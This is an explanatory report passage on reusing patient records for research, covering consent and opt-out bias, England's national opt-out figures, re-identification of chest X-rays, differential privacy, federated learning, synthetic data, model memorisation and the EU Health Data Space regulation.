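The formula also shows when refusals do not distort the odds ratio. If smokers agree less often than non-smokers, but having cancer does not affect whether people agree, the fraction is 1. A study can therefore have too few smokers and still measure the effect of smoking correctly.

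Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, simulated ten million people among whom anxiety and a rare cancer were unrelated. When opting out depended on only one of the conditions, the estimated association between them was less precise but unbiased. When it depended on both, a false association could appear.

High participation limits the distortion. If no more than 10% of people refuse in any of the four groups, the fraction must lie between 0.81 and about 1.23, so a true odds ratio of 2 would appear as between 1.6 and 2.5. But a low overall refusal rate doesn't guarantee a low rate in every group. In the example, all 200 smokers with cancer could refuse and the overall rate would barely change.

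Statisticians can sometimes correct for refusals. If too few young men agree, for example, statisticians can give more weight to those who do. This works only if the young men who agree resemble those who refuse, and researchers usually cannot check because they cannot see the refusers' records. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe a dispute over how much bias refusals cause. Rothstein and Shoben used a hypothetical study to argue that the bias is usually small. Groenwold and colleagues then put other possible values into the same study and got much larger errors.

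Refusals also make a study smaller, but this is often a lesser problem than bias. Tazare and colleagues imagined a study of ten million adults with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. That chance would fall to 78% if 5% of the adults opted out at random, and to 71% if 20% did. Researchers might make up for the lost records by adding another year of data, but more records of the same kind would not remove a bias.

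### Who agrees and who refuses

De Man and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in which researchers had sought permission to reuse routine records. In the 13 that asked people to opt in, 84% agreed overall, but two large American studies supplied about two-thirds of the people in that average. Rates in individual studies ranged from 18.6% to 99%, with a median of about 66%. In the one study that used only an opt-out, 96.8% of patients stayed in.

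Berry and colleagues in South Australia ran the only trial in the review that directly compared opt-in with opt-out consent. They randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to one of two letters about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. 21% of mothers took part when they had to reply to agree, compared with 96% when they had to reply to refuse. About three-quarters therefore seem to have gone along with whichever default their letter set. The trial doesn't show what the mothers who didn't reply wanted, or whether they had read the letter.

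It does show that the rule affected who took part. Under the opt-in rule, mothers with a university education were more than three times as likely to agree as those who had left school at about 16, and older and richer mothers also agreed more often. Under the opt-out rule, participation did not differ significantly by age, education or income.

Other studies in the review found different patterns. In a British study of anaemia by Damery and colleagues, people over 60, women and people from deprived areas were less likely to agree. Knoester and colleagues, who studied Dutch users of an epilepsy drug, found that sicker patients refused more often. An earlier review of 17 studies, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite, found that people who agreed differed from those who refused in age, sex, race, education, income and health, but not in a consistent direction. Researchers therefore cannot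 assume that the people who refuse in their study resemble those who refused in another.

Elwood and colleagues examined New Zealand's breast cancer register, the closest example to the cancer study. About 90% of women with invasive cancer had given consent. The cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 3% of these women, compared with 13% of those without recorded consent. A study of only the women who consented would miss many of the most serious cases and probably make survival look better than it was. The data didn't separate women who declined from any who were never offered a consent form.

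De Man and colleagues also found higher agreement for broad consent (90%) than for specific consent (79%). The way researchers asked may explain much of the difference, so these figures don't show that people prefer broad consent. All four broad-consent studies asked people during their care or as they entered it, while all eight studies that relied on the post sought specific consent. Postal requests had an agreement rate of only 57%.

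Hospitals could give patients a consent form at registration instead of using an opt-out. When staff did this in a study by Yawn and colleagues, 92% of nearly 16,000 American patients agreed. The hospital group could do the same with new patients, but it would still have to decide what to do about the million records it already holds. Patients at a reception desk also may not feel entirely free to refuse.

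### Opting out in England

England has had a single national opt-out since May 2018. It stops most uses of a patient's confidential information for research and planning, but doesn't affect the patient's care. According to NHS England's *National data opt out*, the choice stays in force after death unless the patient has changed it. The cancer team would therefore lose access to the records of some patients, both living and dead.

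UKHSA's *Approval standards and guidelines* explains that a patient who has opted out can still agree to a particular study, and that ministers can grant exemptions. Data held by family doctors has a separate opt-out. NHS Kent and Medway tells patients to ask their practice for it, so somebody who wants both has to opt out twice.

The table shows the share of patients with a national opt-out. The earliest figure is from *National data opt out programme*, a paper on maternity statistics, and the latest is from Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*.

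| Date | Share opted out | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 2.8% | *National data opt out programme* |
| End of May 2021 | 2.77% | Tazare and colleagues |
| End of June 2021 | 4.97% | Tazare and colleagues |
| November 2021 | 5.39% | Tazare and colleagues |
| November 2024 | 5.40% | NHS England |
| End of May 2026 | 5.62% | Understanding Patient Data |

Most of the increase in opt-outs came in one month. In May 2021, the government announced a central database of coded records from family doctors, and campaigners urged people to opt out before a deadline in June. More than 1.3 million did. The share of people opted out then hardly changed for three years, which suggests that people opt out mainly in response to particular plans.

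The same thing may be happening on a smaller scale in 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*, reports that about 60,000 people opted out in four months amid publicity about Palantir, the American software company behind an NHS data platform. That is about 0.1% of England's population. In a letter, the health minister put the share of people who had opted out before the 2021 increase at below 1%, but the published counts show it was already almost 3%.

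Opt-out rates vary by sex, age and area, so the people who opt out are not a random sample. In June 2021, 5.5% of women and 4.4% of men had opted out. The share ranged from 1.4% of children under 10 to 6.4% of people in their thirties, and across local areas from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham. Tazare and colleagues found no clear link with deprivation. In a few practices, every patient had an opt-out in 2018, so it is doubtful that they had all chosen it themselves.

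Nobody knows how much these refusals have distorted research. The privacy campaign group medConfidential argues in *GPDOO numbers* (2026) that researchers would have publicised any serious effect, and says the disaster the English cancer registry predicted has not happened. That is some evidence against a catastrophe. But Tazare and colleagues point out that opting out removes the data needed to measure the bias, so researchers could be getting wrong answers without noticing.

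Opt-out rates for research seem to have been similar elsewhere, though the figures are few and old. In the Australian trial, 4.4% of mothers refused, as did about 3% of patients in the opt-out study that Jacobsen and colleagues carried out in Minnesota in the 1990s.

### What people say about being asked

Patients' silence is weak evidence that they agree to share their data if they don't know they can object. In a survey of 1,279 British adults that Understanding Patient Data published in 2026, 36% didn't know they could opt out and another 21% were unsure. Rosenblat (2026), in *All my best tips on how to opt out of data sharing*, warns American patients that medical providers often mention an opt-out without explaining how to use it.

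In the British survey, 27% of respondents thought they had opted out, about five times the official share in England. Some may have confused the national opt-out with the one at their doctor's practice, or with a choice they made on a website. Researchers are probably using the records of many people who believe they have refused. A hospital that relied on an opt-out could reduce this problem by showing patients their current choice when it sends them a test result by app or letter.

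The survey found that 89% of people were comfortable with the use of their data, but that includes 49% who said it depended on the situation. Among people who were comfortable, 41% said they had opted out. Since most people who think they have opted out apparently haven't, this figure is better evidence of what they wanted than of what they did. It suggests that people can support research and still want to control their own records.

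*Let's get the best quality research we can* (Hill, Turner and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 27 papers on attitudes to the use of existing records and found no agreement on the best form of consent. People generally saw the value of research, but many wanted researchers to ask for their consent out of respect. They were more willing to allow the use of their data if it was anonymous and less willing if a company would profit.

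Hill and colleagues also held focus groups with 19 men aged 54 to 69. All said they would let researchers see their records if asked, but they were evenly divided on whether researchers could go ahead without asking. After a presentation on selection bias, the reluctant men became more accepting. This shows that the reasons for not asking can persuade people, but the researchers giving the presentation had an interest in the answer. Only 19 of the roughly 320 men invited took part, so the focus groups may also have suffered from selection bias.

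People who are willing to share their health data may still want to be asked first. *Social inequalities in cancer in Germany* cites a survey of more than 800 people in which 97% of cancer patients were willing to share their data. Those patients might still have resented learning that a hospital had shared it without telling them. Ploug cites an American study of a proposed national biobank in which 75% of people said they would have more trust if researchers sought consent for every use of their samples. Few people in such surveys have to deal with the requests this would involve, so they may overstate how often they want to be asked.

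### Whether bias justifies compulsion

Ploug accepts, for the sake of argument, that asking for consent will sometimes bias results, but he thinks this is a weak reason to make participation compulsory. The possibility of bias cannot create a duty to take part. It could only be a reason to enforce a duty patients already had, and he has argued that they have none. He adds that differences between those who agree and those who refuse don't always bias results, and that biased results don't always reach patients or hurt them.

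The formula for the odds ratio supports Ploug's distinction between refusal and bias. His point about duty is less decisive because it responds to Porsdam Mann and colleagues' claim that patients ought to share their records. Vayena and Tasioulas need to show only that researchers have no duty to ask patients, which could be true even if patients have no duty to share.

A stronger objection is that compulsion would usually gain little over a well-run opt-out. If the cancer team's patients refused at the English rate, the team would lose five or six of its hundred new cases a year. If people who later developed the cancer refused twice as often, it would lose about eleven. Those losses matter, but the team might make up for them by including another hospital. Removing the choice could also reduce patients' trust in the hospital, and those who could no longer opt out might protect themselves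 by telling their doctors less.

Denying patients the right to refuse would help research most when a disease is very rare, because a handful of refusals could ruin a study. But those patients are also the easiest to identify from their records, so a leak could harm them most. If a country has only forty such patients, a research team can usually ask each one who is still alive.

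## How far technical protection can hide the patient

If the hospital group could give the cancer team data that were both useful and anonymous, the two rights would hardly conflict, and the group would have much less reason to ask for permission. Removing names does not achieve this. Computer scientists have therefore tried adding noise to results, training models without moving the records, and creating artificial patients.

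### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose the group deletes names and patient numbers but keeps each patient's date of birth, sex and district. An 80-year span contains about 29,000 birth dates, so on average 34 of the million patients share each one, and about 17 of those are the same sex. If the patients live in 50 districts of equal size, there are about 2.9 million possible combinations of the three details, and around 70% of patients would have one that no other patient shares. A neighbour who knew a patient's date of birth could probably find her record and read the rest of it.

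The best-known estimates for real populations are old. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode probably singled out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle put the figure at 63% in 2006, using newer census data. In 2019, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

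In the 1990s, Sweeney had already found the hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by matching insurance data without names to a voter list. But newspapers had reported Weld's hospital stay, and the list did not include every resident, so the same match would have been less certain for an ordinary patient.

The group could blur the details by keeping only the year of birth and a larger region. Under a rule called k-anonymity, each record must share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others, so someone who knows only those details has at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right record. But if all k patients have the same diagnosis, that person still learns the diagnosis. A patient's history can also be as distinctive as her address, and the cancer team cannot blur the history much because the team is looking for unusual sequences of results and visits.

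### Matching X-rays to the same patient

The anatomy visible in a medical image can be enough to identify the patient. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The publisher had replaced the names with numbers and put black boxes over any personal details in the images. The researchers trained a neural network to compare two X-rays and score how likely they were to show the same person.

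They tested the network on 100,000 pairs of images from patients it had not seen before. In half the pairs, both images came from the same patient. The network classified 95.6% of all pairs correctly. Its AUC was 0.994, which means it would score a random pair from the same patient higher than a random pair from different patients 99.4% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Patients remained recognisable as they aged and developed new illnesses. One version of the network recognised 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. New diseases made almost no difference, apparently because the network relied mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs. A second network ranked images by their similarity to a given X-ray. Its top match showed the right patient 99.6% of the time, and 94.4% in a collection from another hospital.

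An attacker would find this harder than the figures suggest. The first network wrongly matched 1.8% of the pairs from different patients, so someone who compared one X-ray with the whole collection could expect about 2,000 false matches. Ranking the images avoids that problem but always produces a top match, even when the person isn't in the collection. The 99.6% figure could be that high only because nearly every image in the test had another image of the same patient to find.

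The attacker also needs an X-ray of a known person, perhaps from a stolen disc, to look up the diagnoses attached to that person's other images. Müller says the software can link anonymised images to non-anonymised ones in other collections. Packhäuser and colleagues warn of that attack, but their experiments only matched images without names to each other.

Researchers have since tried to disguise the images. *Deep Learning-based Anonymization of Chest Radiographs* (2022) presented software that slightly warps each X-ray. The warping cut the AUC for re-identification from 0.818 to 0.577 with little effect on the detection of disease. *LAPIS* (2026) tested a newer method against attackers who had adapted to it. The AUC for linking a patient's X-rays fell from 0.961 to 0.791, while diagnostic AUC fell by 0.012. The two results are hard to compare because the attackers' AUCs differed before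 the images were disguised. But at 0.791, an attacker would still score a pair of X-rays from the same patient above a pair from different patients about four times in five.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much the output of an analysis can depend on any one record, which makes it useful even when nobody can disguise the records themselves. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, a review of 74 studies, give the standard definition:

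Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- **D** and **D′** are two datasets that differ in one record. For example, D includes a particular patient and D′ does not. The inequality must also hold with the two swapped.
- **M** is the analysis, including the random noise it adds, and **M(D)** is its result on dataset D.
- **S** is any set of possible results, such as "more than 100 cases". The symbol ∈ means "is in".
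- **Pr** is the probability of getting such a result, given the noise.
- **ε** (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The number e is about 2.718, so e^ε is the most by which one record can multiply the probability of a result when δ is zero.
- **δ** (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. Researchers often set it at around one divided by the number of records.

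Suppose the cancer team publishes the number of new cases in a region. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so the team can achieve ε = 1 and δ = 0 by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 1. If the true count is 104, the team might publish 105.2. Halving ε would double the noise. Publishing two such counts from the same records would use a total privacy budget of ε = 2.

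The strength of the protection depends heavily on ε. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a certain patient is in a register of people with HIV. If δ is zero, seeing the result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. When ε is 1, they rise to at most 2.718 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. When ε is 8, they could rise to 2,981 to 99, or about 97%.

These figures are upper limits, and real attackers usually learn much less. *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) found that even very large privacy budgets were enough to stop attackers from reconstructing training images, with a negligible loss of model accuracy. Ziller and colleagues concluded that using no differential privacy at all on sensitive data is negligent. But a budget that prevents reconstruction may not stop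 an attacker from working out whether someone was in the dataset, which is easier than reconstructing a scan.

Many systems also guarantee privacy for each image rather than each patient, so the protection is weaker for a patient with several images. If she has four X-rays in the data and ε is 1 for each, her overall limit is e^4. The attacker's 1% estimate could then rise to about 36%, even if δ is zero.

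Differential privacy also does not hide what a study discovers about people in general. In *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare*, Rahimian, Panny and Joshi (2026) imagine a patient with a heart condition that adds 2% to her risk of a stroke. A stroke costs $30,000, so an insurer that knew about her condition would charge her $600 more. If she joins a trial whose results are released with differential privacy at ε = 1, the insurer's estimate of her risk can rise from 0.01% to at most about 0.027%, which would add about $5 to her premium.

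That limit applies only to what the insurer learns because she took part. If the trial shows that her condition causes strokes, an insurer that already knows she has it can charge her more whether or not she joined. Differential privacy would protect the obese man from the effects of a finding about obesity no better than anonymity would.

### What the protection costs in accuracy

Developers normally train a model by adjusting it slightly after each batch of examples. The usual private method, DP-SGD, calculates the adjustment for each example separately and shrinks any that exceed a fixed size. It then averages them and adds noise before changing the model. This limits the influence of each example but makes learning less precise.

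Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, measured the loss on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They trained models to detect pneumonia, an enlarged heart and two other conditions, and to identify X-rays with no finding. Some models started from random settings, while others had already been trained on photographs or on a sixth collection of X-rays. The table shows the average AUC as a percentage, where 50 is no better than guessing.

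| What the model had learned from before | ε up to 1 | ε up to 9 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, without privacy | 82.1 | 83.0 | 87.1 |
| Chest X-rays, with privacy | 77.2 | 77.9 | 84.4 |
| Unlabelled web images | 73.2 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
| Labelled photographs | 66.8 | 72.6 | 84.6 |
| Nothing | 52.1 | 52.9 | 63.9 |

Strict privacy therefore lowered performance by about 5 points in the best case and by almost 18 when the model had learned from labelled photographs. For the best model, a much weaker guarantee (a large ε) recovered only about one of the five points, so a hospital using that model would have little reason to choose the weaker guarantee. On the two datasets where the researchers tried it, adjusting only a small set of added parameters roughly halved the drop in performance.

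However, the best model was first trained on 153,255 X-rays without any privacy guarantee, so strong protection for one hospital's patients would depend partly on using X-rays from another hospital's patients without that protection. Using differential privacy in that first stage as well lowered the score by about another 5 points.

The cancer team could lose more than this. On the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training images, the model that had learned from labelled photographs fell from 88.5 to 59.4 under the strictest privacy budget. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that strict privacy often caused severe losses, particularly with complex or under-represented data. With only about a hundred new cases a year, the team would have few examples to learn a faint pattern from.

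### Whether small groups lose more

The noise that differential privacy adds can obscure a statistic about a small group while hardly affecting one about a large group. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) explains that the noise in a private statistic about n people is proportional to 1/(εn), where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For a group that makes up a share p of those people, the noise relative to the group's size is proportional to 1/(εnp). If the group is 1% of the patients, its relative noise is therefore 100 times that of the whole population. When differential privacy is used to train a model, it also shrinks the largest adjustments to the model, which often come from unusual patients.

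The medical evidence is less clear than the theory. In Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' strictest privacy setting, patients aged 70 or over had the worst results in 20 of 25 combinations of dataset and starting point. For the best model, privacy protection lowered the score of the worst-served group by 5.9 points, compared with 5.1 overall. For the model that had learned from unlabelled web images, the worst-served group lost 15.6 points, compared with 12.5 overall. For the model that had learned from labelled photographs, the two losses were almost the same, and the gap between age groups narrowed slightly because the model got worse for everyone.

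Older patients are not always a small group. In one of the datasets, drawn mainly from intensive care, the median age was 68. The researchers could not compare ethnic groups because their versions of the datasets did not record race.

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites several studies in which private training widened gaps in accuracy for under-represented groups. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, however, cite an earlier study of a large chest X-ray collection that mostly found no such widening by age or sex. Most of the 74 studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed did not examine subgroups. A hospital that relies on an average score could easily miss such gaps.

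### Training without moving the records

Federated learning trains a shared model while each hospital keeps its own records. A central server sends the same model to several hospitals, and each trains it on its own patients' data. The hospitals return their changes to the model, the server averages them into a new model, and the process repeats. The cancer team could learn from many hospitals this way without holding a copy of anyone's file.

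This removes the risk that a central store of records will leak, but the changes to the model can still reveal patient data. In a simple model that predicts a disease from a list of test results, the change for one patient is her results multiplied by the model's error. If the model also has a constant term, the change to that term equals the error, so anyone who sees both changes can divide the first by the second and recover her results exactly. This is harder, but sometimes still possible, when each change combines more patients or the model is more complex.

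Rahimian and colleagues therefore say hospitals need to combine federated learning with formal privacy guarantees. Each hospital can add noise before sending its changes to the model, or the server can add it after combining them. The first option protects patients even from the server but usually requires more noise overall. Hospitals can also hide their individual contributions with encryption methods that give the server access only to the combined changes, but these methods do not stop the finished model from retaining details about a patient.

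Federated learning also does not do the linking that the cancer study needs. If one hospital has a patient's early blood tests and another has her diagnosis, neither can learn the connection from its own files, so someone still has to match the two records first.

### Artificial patients

Synthetic data are artificial records that a model generates after learning from real ones. A synthetic patient may have a plausible age, diagnosis and set of blood results without corresponding to any real person. A hospital could let students or programmers use such records freely if the model had learned only general patterns.

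A model that generates synthetic records can produce near-copies of the real patient records it learned from. Mustaquim (2025), in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, designed an attack that needs only the synthetic records. It groups similar records into clusters and uses them to infer whose records were in the training data. In tests on health and financial data, the attack detected some training records even when the generator had used differential privacy. This is consistent with the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy, which limits leakage but doesn't rule it out, and allows a good deal when the privacy parameter ε is large.

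Hospitals also have trouble telling which generator is safest. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) compared the privacy tests that the developers of four prominent generators had reported. The only test common to all four was membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a patient was in the training data, but the developers used different attacks and measures, so their results were hard to compare. An attack that does badly on average may still confidently identify a few patients with rare conditions.

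A generator that removes unusual patients might also remove the early signs the cancer team hopes to find, while one that reproduces those signs faithfully might expose the patients who had them. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* cites work in which private synthetic data kept their overall accuracy but often worsened fairness for minority groups. Synthetic records seem safer for testing software than for discovering a rare pattern, and the team would still have to check any discovery against real records.

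### Whether trained models remember patients

A hospital that releases a trained model instead of its records needs to know whether the model has memorised any of the patients in them. This is difficult to test, because a good model should be able to predict a patient's next diagnosis without having seen her file. For example, a model that predicts HIV in a patient with very few of a certain kind of white blood cell may have learned the general link between the two, rather than memorised her record.

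*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) tested for memorisation by giving each patient a random label, A or B. The researchers trained a model on the coded histories of 228,508 patients with these labels attached. Medical knowledge could not predict the labels, so a model could recover them only through memorisation. The AUC was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500, the level of chance, for other patients, so the model had memorised a little. When the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, it recovered nearly every label.

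They also tested an ordinary model, without labels, on patients with a diagnosis of depression. They gave it just enough of each history to distinguish that patient from everyone in the training data, leaving out the diagnosis. At its best stage of training, the model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for patients it had trained on and 16.8% for patients it had never seen. The similar rates are reassuring, but the prompts were short and the model had only about 50 million parameters.

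Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested another model trained on the same public hospital dataset. Given only basic facts such as age, the model did not reveal any sensitive diagnosis. Its predictions improved with more of the patient's history, though much of the improvement could be ordinary medical inference. To distinguish inference from memorization, the researchers changed details such as the patient's age. If a prediction disappears after a small change, the model may have memorized one patient's record. They warned that patients with rare diagnoses and those over 85 need particular protection, because any leaked information would be easier to trace to them.

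Free text looks much riskier. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 hospital records with identifying details deliberately left in. The model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. In 200 outputs that resembled the original notes, reviewers found another 98 sensitive details outside the standard definition of protected information, such as family relationships and histories of substance use. They also found 30 identifying details that an automatic detection tool had missed.

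Training raised the model's diagnostic accuracy from 48.6% to 54.8%. Stopping early would not have solved the problem of memorisation, which rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Li and colleagues' model was much larger than Stibbe and colleagues' and was trained on data from fewer patients, so free text alone may not explain the difference between their results.

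A model can also reveal that someone was in its training data without reproducing any of their record. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) found limited but measurable leakage of this kind from a model that answers clinical questions. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found much more leakage in some chest X-ray models. They trained 200 versions of each model, each on a different half of the same group of patients, and tested whether the scores revealed who had been included.

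Leakage depended heavily on the model's design. With one set of image features, a simple model had a leakage AUC of 0.694, compared with 0.907 for a more complex one. Their diagnostic scores were almost the same, at 0.772 and 0.766. Few people could carry out the attack, because the attacker must already have the patient's image and be able to train many comparison models. Askari and Golnari also cite a large audit by Knolle and colleagues in which the risk was concentrated in a small share of patients.

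### What a hospital can still owe

Vayena and Tasioulas argue that a right to "foolproof anonymization" makes no sense if nobody can implement it, since a duty must be feasible. The evidence largely supports their claim that nobody can. Removing names from chest X-rays left the images linkable, and four years of work on disguising the images since 2022 has not fully solved the problem.

But perfect anonymity is possible if the data don't have to be useful. With ε and δ both at zero, the probability of each result would be the same whatever the records contained, so nobody could learn anything about a patient or about pancreatic cancer. The real objection to perfect anonymity is that it would prevent too much research, so Vayena and Tasioulas have to rely on their other condition, that a duty must not be unduly burdensome. A hospital can measure how much partial protection weakens a model.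 It might reasonably accept a loss of 5 points to protect its patients and refuse a loss of 18, depending on how many illnesses the weaker model would miss.

Some protections add almost no burden. A developer who chose Askari and Golnari's leakier model could not call the safer one too burdensome, because the two were equally accurate. Removing names from notes before training is also feasible, even though software misses some of them. The hospital group could owe its patients both measures, and a test for memorisation before it releases a model, without owing them perfect anonymity.

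The evidence also limits what Vayena and Tasioulas can conclude about consent. In their example of research without consent, the study either rules out identification or can remedy any harm. A study that needs detailed individual records can rarely rule out identification, so it has to rely on remedies, and no remedy can make people forget a diagnosis they have read. Patients with rare conditions are the most exposed to this harm, and private training may also serve them worst. The hospital therefore has more reason to ask for their permission than for that of most other patients, even if its average risk of a leak is very low.

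## Laws that control the use of health data as well as its collection

No technique reliably hides every patient's identity in a useful dataset, so the hospital group also needs rules about what people may do with the records. Consent forms and privacy notices mostly apply when an organisation collects data or agrees to share them. Some newer laws also govern what researchers do once they have access, which is the stage at which Vayena and Tasioulas wanted the duties to apply.

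### One request under the European Health Data Space

The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which sets up the European Health Data Space. Part of it helps patients and doctors see records across borders. Its fourth chapter covers secondary use and will apply from 26 March 2029. Suppose the hospital group is in an EU country and the cancer team applies for data soon after that date.

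The group could not simply refuse, because public and private holders of health data must supply the data when a permit requires it. Only individuals and very small businesses are exempt, and a country can remove those exemptions. The duty covers patient records and death registers, so the team could find out which patients later died of the cancer. From March 2031, it will also cover genetic data and data from clinical trials.

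A public authority called a health data access body decides whether the team gets the data. The request goes through six stages:

1. The team names everyone who would see the data, explains the study and its expected benefit, and lists the data it wants.
2. The access body checks the purpose, the team's qualifications and safeguards, and whether the team needs all the data. It has three months to decide and can take three more.
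3. If it grants a permit, it asks the hospital group for the records. The group has three months, which the access body can extend by another three.
4. The access body prepares the data, which can include combining the records with the death register and replacing names with codes. It normally has two months.
5. The team analyses the data in a secure research environment, which the regulation calls a secure processing environment. It can take away only results that contain no personal data.
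6. The team publishes its results, normally within 18 months of finishing.

The team could therefore wait eight months for the data, or fourteen if the access body used both extensions. A permit lasts for up to ten years, and the access body can renew it once for up to ten more.

The access body must provide anonymous data if that is enough for the study. The cancer team could probably show that anonymous data would not be enough, because it has to follow each patient's results over several years. It would then receive pseudonymised records, while the access body or a trusted third party kept the key. If the team noticed something important about one patient's health, it would have to tell the access body, which would alert the hospital. National law determines how the hospital then tells the patient or her doctor, and she can ask not to be told.

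The permitted purposes include teaching, improving care and scientific research that contributes to public health. Research can include developing products and training algorithms, so companies as well as universities can apply for data. Only public bodies can obtain data for public health monitoring, policymaking and official statistics.

The regulation also forbids using the data to make decisions that harm a person or group, such as refusing them a job or raising their insurance premiums. Nobody may use the data for marketing or to develop harmful products such as tobacco. Anyone who breaks these rules, tries to re-identify a patient or removes personal data from the secure environment faces a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher.

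These bans cover only data obtained through the scheme, so they would not stop an insurer from charging obese customers more after reading a published study.

### Opting out and being overruled

Under Article 71, a patient can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision later. The opt-out applies only to permits that the access body grants afterwards. If she opted out in the second year of a ten-year permit, the cancer team could keep using her record until the permit expired. The opt-out also does not cover data in which nobody can identify her, and a holder that no longer needs to know who its patients are does not have to keep their identities just to honour opt-outs.

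A member state can pass a law that lets some applicants use the records of people who have opted out. Three conditions must hold:

- **The applicant** is a public body with a public health mandate, or someone carrying out public health tasks or working for a public authority.
- **The purpose** is public health, policymaking, official statistics or research "for important reasons of public interest".
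- **The need** is real, because the applicant cannot obtain the data in another timely and effective way under equivalent conditions.

A university team acting on its own would fail the first condition however deadly the disease, but it might pass if the health ministry had commissioned the study. This condition gives patients some protection against researchers who merely find refusals inconvenient, but it also lets a government override refusals for studies it favours. The national law must still be proportionate and respect the essence of patients' rights, and a court can enforce those requirements.

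The scheme meets some of Tasioulas's four conditions better than others. Access bodies must publish applications, permits and refusals, which does much to ensure openness, and the regulation punishes discrimination directly. Checks on what leaves the secure environment reduce the danger from some queries. But the regulation does little to ensure fair sharing, since a company must publish its results but can still charge a high price for the product. It also lets patients opt out, which Tasioulas would have resisted if many people were likely to do so.

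### How far the scheme had got by late 2026

Researchers could not yet apply under the scheme in December 2026. By 26 March 2027, member states must tell the European Commission which access bodies they have chosen, and the Commission must set the technical rules, including those for secure environments. Its draft rules for HealthData@EU, the network that will link the national systems, were open for comment until 29 September 2026, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026). Digital Policy Alert records an earlier consultation, in April and May, on how holders should describe their datasets in a common catalogue.

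A European project called TEHDAS2 is writing the practical guidance. *European Health Data Space (EHDS) Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (Henry-Eude, 2026) lists guidelines on fees, opt-outs, linking datasets and telling patients about findings. TEHDAS2 has also published specifications for secure environments, which it describes as non-binding. The project was due to end in December 2026.

In *Workshop on gaps and future needs for successful implementation*, Drakvik, Franki and Peltola (2026) summarised a meeting of about 130 people working on the scheme. Speakers from national bodies described shortages of money and technical staff, and said that nobody had properly defined how researchers would use secure environments across borders. A team might therefore have a legal right to apply for records from three countries long before it had a practical way to analyse them together.

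A Nordic project also warned the workshop that even a rumour of access by a controversial organisation could lead many people to opt out of everything. The surge in opt-outs in England in 2021 makes this believable. The project recommended letting people refuse particular users, so that a boycott of one company would not also remove records from a university's cancer study. The regulation requires an opt-out that is easy to use and understand, but it does not require that people be able to choose between users.

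### What the GDPR already allows

Until 2029, a team in the EU has to rely on national arrangements under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which will continue to apply alongside the new scheme. Anyone who processes health data under the GDPR needs both a general legal basis under Article 6, such as consent or a task in the public interest, and an exception to Article 9's ban on processing health data.

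One exception is explicit consent, and another is scientific research based on EU or national law. That law must be proportionate, respect the essence of data protection and provide specific safeguards. A hospital can therefore release records for research without consent if its country has passed such a law.

Several other provisions relax the usual rules for research:

- **A new purpose.** Organisations normally cannot reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, but the GDPR does not treat research as incompatible if the safeguards are in place.
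- **Storage.** Researchers can keep data for longer than other users.
- **Notice.** A team that gets records from a hospital need not contact every patient if that would take disproportionate effort. It must protect patients in other ways, for example by publishing information about the study.
- **Deletion and objection.** Researchers can refuse to delete data if deletion would seriously harm the study. Patients can object to research, unless it is necessary for a task carried out in the public interest.

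In return, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers must use no more personal data than they need, and must work with data that don't identify anyone if the study allows it.

The main weakness of these provisions is that they rely so much on national law. Countries can also add their own conditions for health and genetic data, so a study might need consent in one country but not in another. The European Health Data Space should reduce this problem by providing a common legal framework for secondary use, although each applicant must still explain which Article 6 basis it relies on.

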